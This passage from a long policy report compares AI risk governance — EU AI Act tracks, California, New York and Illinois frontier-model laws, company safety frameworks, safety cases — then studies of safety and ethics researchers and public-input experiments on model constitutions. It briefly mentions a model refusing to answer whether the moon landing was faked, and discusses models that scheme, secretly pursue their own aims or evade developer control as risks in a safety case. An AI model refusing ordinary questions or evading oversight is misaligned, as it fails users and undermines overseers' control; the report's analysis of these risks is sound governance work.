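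On this track, elected politicians decided which uses were dangerous enough to need special rules, and the duties extend well beyond the developer. By the contrasts Singhal draws, this track is closer to safety than to security. He approves of it, and of the EU's revised product liability rules, which widen the range of businesses that can be liable for a faulty AI product. He complains that responsibility still stops at the model and doesn't reach the people whose judgements went into it. That complaint is about who gets the blame, and it gives no reason to think that the rules on high-risk uses ignore what society tolerates.

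The other track covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, however people later use the model. The provider must evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to do this. These rules concern consequences for society as a whole, but they apply to a company because of the size of its model.

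The two sets of rules also take effect years apart. Those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk uses were due to follow, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The rules were delayed partly so that companies would have the technical standards they need before the duties begin.

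In December 2026 the European rules on large models are in force, but the main rules on how an employer or a police force uses one will not apply until December 2027. This order is unsurprising, since only a few companies build the largest models, while standards for high-risk uses have to work in schools, power stations and border posts.

### From California's veto to Illinois's auditors

American states have mostly focused on the model. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent mass casualties and enormous financial damage and would have applied to models that were very expensive to train. Wang compared it with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which addresses harms such as discrimination in ordinary use. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. For example, a hiring tool might never help anyone build a weapon but still reject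 applicants because of their race.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. This is the deployment view. It is a good objection to a law about hiring or lending, but a weaker one to a law about weapons and attacks on infrastructure, because a model that can help with those is dangerous to release whoever its main customers are.

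A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which did not adopt the approach his message seemed to call for. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them and addresses catastrophic risks, including the possibility that a model evades its developer's control. The biggest change was in who judges whether a risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a standard that a court could have applied against a developer's own opinion. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It penalises those that break their own rules or fail to report critical incidents, but as *The Conscience Fallacy* notes, it creates no new liability for the harm itself.

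New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that both states' laws and parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

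Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm expects the three states' rules to work as a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three.

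A compliance audit checks the company's conduct. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test every new model for three dangerous abilities and to have two executives sign the results. An auditor can find out whether the tests took place, whether anyone altered the results and whether the executives signed before the release. This is valuable because a company under pressure might otherwise skip a test without anyone outside knowing. But a developer could pass the audit with a model whose remaining risk most people in Illinois would reject, if its framework allowed that much risk. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit. According to the company's policy, it covers procedure, not substantive outcomes.

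The laws and the frameworks have also shaped each other. GovAI credits the companies' frameworks with providing a foundation for California's, New York's and the EU's rules. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the legal requirements, and keeps its older *Preparedness Framework* for managing what it considers the most serious risks. Laws and company frameworks may define catastrophe differently. California's threshold is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither this threshold nor the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold for "severe harm" is a scientific finding, and a cyberattack that killed 200 people would be well above the first and well below the second.

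### One prescription at a time

Rules could also require checks on a system's individual decisions. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

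In this scheme the thing to be made safe is a prescription, and doctors judge it. They need to notice when a patient has described rosacea instead of acne, or is pregnant and shouldn't use one of the creams, but they don't need to know how many operations it took to train the model.

The stages give some idea of what the state could learn. If one prescription in 100 were harmful and physicians recognised every such case, they would still have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. By the 500th patient, that chance would fall below 1 per cent. If the fault affected only one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among the first 500 would be about 61 per cent. Physicians may also become less alert and, after approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row, only glance at the next, much as people who supervise self-driving cars become less attentive to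 the road.

These limits seem acceptable for acne cream because most mistakes would be small, someone would probably notice them and a doctor could put them right. Staged review depends on those conditions. It would not work for attacks by Astra on power stations, because it would mean letting 100 attacks happen so that an engineer could review them. OpenAI's criterion that a harm be immediate or beyond remedy identifies cases where people can't wait to learn from early mistakes. Company frameworks and staged review therefore suit different dangers, and a hospital that uses a powerful general model may face both kinds.

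Under staged review, someone would still have to judge what is tolerable. Physicians can say whether a prescription was right, but somebody else would have to choose the numbers 100 and 500, and to choose acne over, say, depression. If a state government made those choices, voters could hold it responsible in a way they can't with OpenAI's leaders.

### What a safety case has to describe

A *safety case* could in principle deal with both kinds of danger. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. Its three parts are a *claim* that could be false, *evidence* such as test results, and an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim.

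For the medical chatbot, the claim might be that adults can safely use it at home to decide whether to see a doctor. The evidence might be a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues. In the argument, the developer would then have to explain why people who imagine having symptoms behave like people who have them. A reviewer who had worked in an emergency department might not accept the explanation.

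Engineers developed safety cases for things like aircraft and nuclear plants, which people build to a specification and then change little. Lee and colleagues describe why the method is harder to apply to AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument often becomes a comparison with whatever people used before. And a hospital may buy its model from a supplier that updates it without notice, so a safety case the hospital approved could be out of date a month later.

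*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a more basic problem, that the safety case did not clearly define what it covered. Google DeepMind had argued in the case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The case left unclear whether "AI model" included tools and memory, and it described the setting only as "internal deployment". That could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees and controlled Search, Gmail and Android.

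This matters because reviewers decide how much evidence to demand partly based on how many dangerous situations a system will be in. An assistant that can read one team's notes might have the same weights and test scores as one that can change the code of Gmail, but an argument good enough for the first could be recklessly weak for the second. Without a description of the setting, the reviewers allowed for wide use and applied the demanding standards it would require. If DeepMind had only a small experiment in mind, some of the reviewers' criticism is too severe. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether the company had relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it as research.

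The case also left "severe harm" undefined. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe, and not the company. The reviewers answered that, without any consensus in society, the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. They settled on a definition of their own: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind's modesty was reasonable in principle, but in practice it passed the decision to six volunteers from outside who had even less authority to speak for society. (The case does deserve credit for being public, as the reviewers emphasise, since they could not have found these gaps otherwise.)

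The six reviewers spent about four months of working time on the review, part of it reconstructing what the case had left out. They all had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, and they expect most successful teams to need similar skills. But most of what they lacked about the setting was ordinary workplace knowledge of which teams would use the model, what for, and who would check its work. The people who run those teams could have told them, even if they knew nothing about machine learning. The reviewers recommend that developers supply a description of the setting, such as one of Leveson's diagrams of who controls what.

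### Who has a formal place

| Instrument | What it treats as the object | Who judges | Formal role for non-technical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A model with certain abilities, and its safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | None in the decision; OpenAI may ask specialists for advice |
| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophic risk from the company's models | Chief executive and one officer, sometimes with the board and trust | None in the decision; external reviewers must know how to test AI |
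| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A system in a listed use | Provider first, then public authorities | People with relevant competence oversee its use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A very large model | Provider, under EU supervision | None in the provider's assessment |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | A very large model | Developer and auditor, with the courts behind them | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A developer's framework and its incidents | Developer; the state enforces the duties | None in setting the thresholds |
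| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus compliance | Developer, then an independent auditor | None in setting the thresholds |
| Safety case | A named system in a named setting | Whoever makes the decision, ideally after outside review | Depends on who writes and reviews it |

Only the EU's rules on high-risk uses guarantee non-technical experts a role. Tying that role to a use makes sense for finding faults, since a recruiter can spot a bad ranking of applicants but not a flaw in a browser. It makes less sense for deciding how much risk should remain. A panel of citizens or emergency planners could hear from OpenAI's testers that a model refuses 91.5 per cent of malicious requests, ask what happens with the rest, and give an opinion on whether to release it. None of the frameworks or state laws requires this kind of consultation.

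The latest changes add more technical scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. All four specialise in testing or inspecting AI. They may well catch mistakes that OpenAI's own staff would miss, and so weaken the complaint that the company evaluates itself. But they are no better qualified than a nurse or a recruiter to say how much risk the public should accept.

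## Surveys and network studies of safety researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for outside reviewers among people who specialise in testing AI. How much that narrows the choice depends on who works on AI safety and whether they collaborate across disciplines. Researchers have studied both questions by analysing publication records and surveying their colleagues.

### Who writes papers with whom

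Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and the safety and ethics of AI. They kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In the published version, the yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

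Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers together. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp. Network researchers call this tendency to work with similar people *homophily*.

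Suppose safety researchers have five links with each other, ethics researchers have three, and two links connect the camps. Eight of the ten links are inside a camp, so homophily is 80 per cent. The figure is lower for each camp taken alone. Safety researchers have seven links, five of them with each other, which is 71 per cent. For ethics researchers it is three out of five, or 60 per cent. The overall figure is higher because a link between the camps is included in both camps' totals but counted only once overall. Roytburg and Miller's figures have the same pattern, with 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics.

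If we add a mixed author who has written with three people from each camp, and count her six links as crossing between camps, homophily falls to 8 out of 16, or 50 per cent. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left such links out, because their three percentages are consistent to the decimal place if only links between two pure authors count. Leaving them out matters a great deal, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network, or 51 per cent, are mixed.

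The 83.1 per cent therefore seems to describe only researchers who have kept to one camp, leaving out the half who had published on both subjects. When two of the researchers it covers write together, they usually come from the same camp. Only about half of such pairs would if they chose partners at random, so they do prefer co-authors from their own camp.

Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. The camps were much closer in this network. Only 46.5 per cent of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper and, on the same reading of the figures, the rest led to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller think a few prolific people produced many of these links. Someone with ten papers of each kind would account for 100 of them.

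### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. They paired researchers from opposite camps and looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ben is on the chain from Ana to Chloe. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, roughly 230 people, were on 88.1 per cent of these chains.

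Most of this apparent fragility would arise in any network where a few people have a great many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains, so the division between the camps adds less than two percentage points. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1 per cent fell to zero, but the same thing happened in their randomised networks.

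The lengths of the chains are better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each camp were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling the camp labels. But some of this apparent distance comes from ethics research being scattered. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, against 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be that close to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

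### What the keywords decide

Keywords are a crude way to sort people. When Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. The language model was meant to remove these mistakes, and it seems to have done well. Two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with 109 and 113 of them. But the model was used only to decide whether a paper belonged in the collection, and the keywords still determined which camp the paper was in.

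Some of the terms could classify people in surprising ways. "Hate speech" and "copyright" are ethics terms, while "testing" and "validation" are safety terms. An engineer who trains a filter to catch hate speech would count as an ethics researcher, though her work is as technical as most of the safety camp's work. If her abstract also mentioned testing the filter, she would count as mixed. The mixed half of the network may therefore include both people who seriously combine the two subjects and people whose abstracts just happen to include a term from the other list.

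The instructions to the language model also defined safety as a set of technical challenges and ethics as a matter of society, morals and philosophy. That definition would probably put a sociologist who studies how hospitals respond to AI accidents in the ethics camp, and her distance from engineers would then look like a gap between ethics and safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a broad definition of AI safety that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, most of both camps would belong to one field, and nearly all of that field's collaborations would be internal.

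The choice of sources is a bigger problem for anyone interested in nurses or lawyers. General conferences on machine learning and language processing supplied 77 per cent of the papers. The collection contains no journals of medicine, law or safety engineering, so a trial like the one in Nairobi's clinics could not be included. The language model was also instructed to reject papers that merely applied AI to another field. A nurse who studies how wards use AI and publishes in a nursing journal is therefore missing from this network altogether.

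Looking beyond computing conferences doesn't necessarily solve this. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large multidisciplinary databases, added papers by following up references, and reduced about 2,800 results to 383. They excluded papers whose contributions applied only to a very particular domain. That makes sense in a search for general methods, but it would remove a study of, say, dosing errors in one kind of hospital software, and non-technical experts are most likely to have something to add to studies of that kind.

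Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review is still useful evidence about what safety researchers do. The most common of eight types of risk was noise and outliers, as when a program misreads a blurred photograph. Existential risk came up in a few papers within the rarest type. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction may put off researchers and practitioners who do safety work for other reasons. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so the balance of topics may have changed since. It also left out the forums where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place.

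### Papers that don't discuss the other field

People can learn from each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this in a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), using the text of 3,555 papers. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety collections and laboratories. They describe four patterns of engagement and used a language model to score each paper, except for 19 whose full text they couldn't get.

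| Pattern | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Puts the two sets of concerns side by side without examining the disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Sets out the disagreements and works on a shared problem | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
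| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's approach | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but the scoring can't show whether a paper leaves out the other field deliberately. Someone who writes about helping a robot's camera cope with fog would count as disengaged, despite having no particular reason to discuss racial bias in lending. The 95.4 per cent figure shows how rarely papers discuss the other field in any depth, and most papers in most fields would probably score badly on a similar test.

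The scores for the rarer patterns are also rough. The researchers checked them by rating 272 papers themselves. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own rating if the reasons convinced them. Agreement on engagement then rose from 0.48 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise must come from the influence of the model's reasons on the researchers' ratings.

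About 31 per cent of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models resistant to attack, a subject of 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. The two fields overlap on questions both can help answer, such as whose values a model should follow, and hardly at all on engineering problems that ethicists can't help with.

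Almost none of the safety papers used methods that involve the people affected by a system. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found researchers in both fields who consider it essential to ask stakeholders what they need from a safe system.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't assume that the fields should merge. They say that separate groups can pursue their own ideas without diluting them to reach agreement, and that researchers who stay out of the dispute can get on with their work. But they also say that people rediscover what the other field already knows, and that a safeguard designed by one group can create a problem that only the other group measures. They cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech from language models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups, which a team measuring only toxicity would have missed.

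### What researchers value and what they do

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why people don't work together, which publication records can't explain. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work (which here includes psychology and the study of how people use computers), 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical theory.

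Survey respondents reported how often they carried out research with human subjects, such as interviews or experiments, and how much they would want to include it in their work. In every discipline, people valued this research more than they practised it. They also preferred studies in real settings to laboratory studies. The trial in Nairobi's clinics fits these preferences.

Bo and colleagues then asked respondents to rate several ways of studying each of four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in places like courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people about 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. This gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers.

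Technical researchers valued studies with people less than their sociotechnical colleagues did, but by these estimates they still preferred such studies by about 0.42 points. The preference shrank by another 0.33 points for future risks, which leaves technical researchers almost indifferent in the case of extinction. That seems reasonable because nobody can run a trial of human extinction, although someone could test whether the people who supervise an AI notice when it deceives them.

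Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. But 77 of the 93 people said they worked in more than one research area. Like the large number of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's network, this suggests that the boundaries are easier to cross than a division into two camps implies.

Researchers rated lack of time as the main thing that had kept them from doing studies with people (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). They rated doubts about whether such studies are useful or reliable much lower, at 1.2. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. The same person described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months' work on a benchmark gives a good result and then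 "it's done". Another interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but had to give it up after losing a grant.

Time, money and participants were about equally scarce across disciplines, but uncertainty about methods varied. It scored 1.9 among both technical and governance researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical ones. A technical researcher who doesn't know how to recruit patients or get approval from an ethics board needs a colleague who does, and one interviewee said such colleagues are hard to find.

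Some of the reluctance is justified. Interviewees complained about badly controlled trials and about studies that measure something vague, like "trust in AI", in unconvincing ways. They also pointed out that companies update models faster than anyone can test them with people. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial, for example, were two years old when the results came out.

Other accounts are about status. A student in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would see her as doing "'woman' research". Another, whose adviser cared about benchmarks, planned to slip the questions he himself thought important into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Someone else said that the conference where Bo and colleagues did most of their recruiting still favoured safety over ethics because the safety groups "have money and presence".

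### Human-washing

Bo and colleagues warn against *human-washing*, where researchers add people to a study superficially so that it looks valid, and they don't conclude that every safety paper should include human subjects. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot pays 30 office workers to read its answers and say whether they seem helpful, then announces that it has tested the product with users. None of the workers was ill or had to describe a symptom or decide whether to call an ambulance. The company would learn nothing about missed strokes, but the announcement might reassure a regulator.

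The danger is greatest if conferences or regulators start to require studies with people before researchers have learned to do them well. The study with office workers would satisfy a rule that only requires human participants. A reviewer would have to judge whether what the participants did resembles how patients use the product, which takes experience that the survey found to be scarce outside the sociotechnical group.

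The survey's own sample has problems. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two communities together. People who see no point in that presumably stayed away. More than 90 per cent of the respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry, where companies build the leading models. Most of the interviewees had already done research with people or something close to it, as had everyone who wrote the study.

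Bo and colleagues think the real divide is wider than the one they measured. That is plausible for technical researchers, since the most sceptical were the least likely to answer. The effect on the comparison is harder to predict, because sociotechnical researchers who avoid the conference may also be sceptical about technical work. The survey was open only to people who already consider themselves safety or ethics researchers, so it can't show why someone like a hospital's risk manager has never thought of joining them.

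### Forums, forecasts and prizes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) look at how people come to join the safety community. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups came together around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future) and the study of risks to humanity's survival.

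Ahmed and colleagues examined four things that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI) and finds forums on the subject. Later she takes a job building language models and reads papers from those forums in her spare time. Nobody in this story keeps anyone out, but a nurse with the same worries would be unlikely to come across the student group or the forums, and might never learn that people were looking for help.

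Funding helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed that year when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on, and its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

*Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's account of the 2023 workshop at Stanford, reports Ahmed's view that shared beliefs had made the community enviably good at building a field and spreading information. It adds that such a uniform community risks excluding outsiders from the conversation. Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the same point at the workshop. He drew a conclusion about wider participation from the mathematics of incomplete objectives, though his paper with Zhuang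 doesn't draw it.

Ahmed and colleagues picked out a community partly by its ideas, so it isn't surprising that its members share them. They also chose not to study the AI ethics community in depth, and it may have its own reading lists and ways of making newcomers feel out of place. Their description also doesn't fit everyone who works on safety. Many of the people who wrote the 383 papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review were trying to make programs cope with noisy data, and may never have visited the forums.

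The safety community also chose some of its distance from academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed suspected that people in AI safety are somewhat prejudiced against universities because they think much of the good work has come from elsewhere.

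Outside checking may be one of the strengths that got lost. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim. The sample is very small, only one person read the papers, and he didn't count how often other AI papers cite such checks. If the pattern holds, outsiders could contribute a good deal by trying to repeat the work.

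### Exclusion or specialisation

The two main possible explanations for this separation are exclusion and ordinary specialisation. In the first, people with relevant knowledge want to take part, but others reject their papers, refuse them funding or don't take them seriously. In the second, people work on what they know and collaborate with colleagues nearby. Either would produce networks with dense clusters and papers that don't discuss the neighbouring field.

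The counts fit specialisation well. The fields work together on values but hardly at all on technical robustness, as one would expect if people cooperate when they have a reason to. The survey also supports this, since researchers blamed a lack of time and money far more than doubts about the method or fears for their careers (0.93). But people whose careers did suffer may have left the field, where the survey couldn't reach them. The student with the unsympathetic adviser and the one worried about "woman research" were clearly under pressure, though 17 interviews can't show how common such cases are.

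Lack of money could fit either explanation. Studies with people cost more for reasons that nobody in AI safety controls. But funders choose what to pay for, and Bo and colleagues note that grant programmes from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute have mainly funded technical work on alignment. By the interviewees' figures, one $300,000 study with people costs as much as 300 computational papers. A funder who judges proposals by the number of papers they will produce would reject such a study, and so exclude social scientists without being prejudiced against them.

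Roytburg and Miller tested their network against random ones, but no real science looks random, so comparing AI safety with other fields would help. The same analysis could be run on cardiologists and cardiac nurses, or on researchers in computer vision and language processing. If about 80 per cent of collaborations in those pairs also stay within each group, the division between safety and ethics needs no special explanation. Comparing problems within AI safety would help too. Human oversight, for example, calls for both engineers and psychologists, so specialists have good reason to work together. An equally wide gap there would suggest that something else was keeping them apart.

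Evidence of exclusion would have to come from failed attempts to publish or win funding, which publication records leave out. Conferences and funders know what they have rejected, and could check whether they reject studies with people more often than technical studies that reviewers consider equally sound. They could also test reviewers by sending them copies of the same paper, some listing the authors in a computer science department and others in a nursing school. Critics of the industry would also like to see records of rejections. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes an argument from the journal issue that carried Ahmed's study, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, any study based on those publications will undercount the critics.

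Funders could test the cost explanation by offering technical researchers money and an experienced partner for a study with patients. If most accepted, cost and know-how were the obstacle, but the obstacle was something else if they still preferred benchmarks. None of this would reach people who have never tried to join. Reaching them would require a survey asking nurses, lawyers and safety inspectors who work with AI whether they had ever offered their knowledge to a safety team and what answer they got.

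## What happened when outsiders were brought in

Since 2023, developers have sometimes asked members of the public what values a model should follow, had clinicians judge its answers to people in distress, and invited crowds to try to make it misbehave. Some of this input changed a model or the tests it has to pass, but the developers usually chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

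### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

By 2023 Anthropic was training its Claude models with a method called constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, the *constitution*, and an AI model uses them to pick the better of two answers. Its choices then shape the final model, much as people's ratings do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic had compiled its own list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

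That year the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to influence technology, tried getting the principles from the public instead. A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

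The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did.

Suppose the larger group makes up two thirds of the participants, and a statement has the support of 95 per cent of that group but only 30 per cent of the smaller one. About 73 per cent of all participants support the statement, so it would win an ordinary vote. But it scores only 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, far below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other scores 0.765 and is included. The researchers chose that cut-off only to give the public's list 95 distinct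 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, and it included the need for answers that suit people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list didn't specifically cover. It also mostly described behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other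 model refused to answer.

People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On a second rating, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which normally means the higher-scoring one is chosen about 53 per cent of the time. The paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model people thought was safer.

Because the two models differed only in their constitutions, this is good evidence that the public's principles changed the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows particular principles. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, such as between being friendly and being blunt about the evidence. Participants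 had no say in the editing and no power to make Anthropic use their list in a product.

### OpenAI's consultation in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its nearest equivalent to a constitution, publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI had chosen requests where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time.

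That figure is less impressive if OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, as its list of limitations suggests, because a random ranking would then agree about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

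Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns and drafted changes by itself. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

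OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its rules on political content for broad audiences, but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on politics. Someone who ranks four answers to a single request has no reason to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million such requests. But the company didn't put that argument to the participants, or check that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

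The public also had the least influence over the rules with the highest authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec contains a small number of rules that nobody outside the company can override, mostly to prevent serious harm, and many defaults that users or developers can change. In its account of the consultation, OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority. Participants were therefore most likely to influence defaults that users could already change themselves.

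### Looking for a trace in the 2026 version

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the balance it strikes. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the changes more fully. Neither account connects any of these changes to the 2025 consultation.

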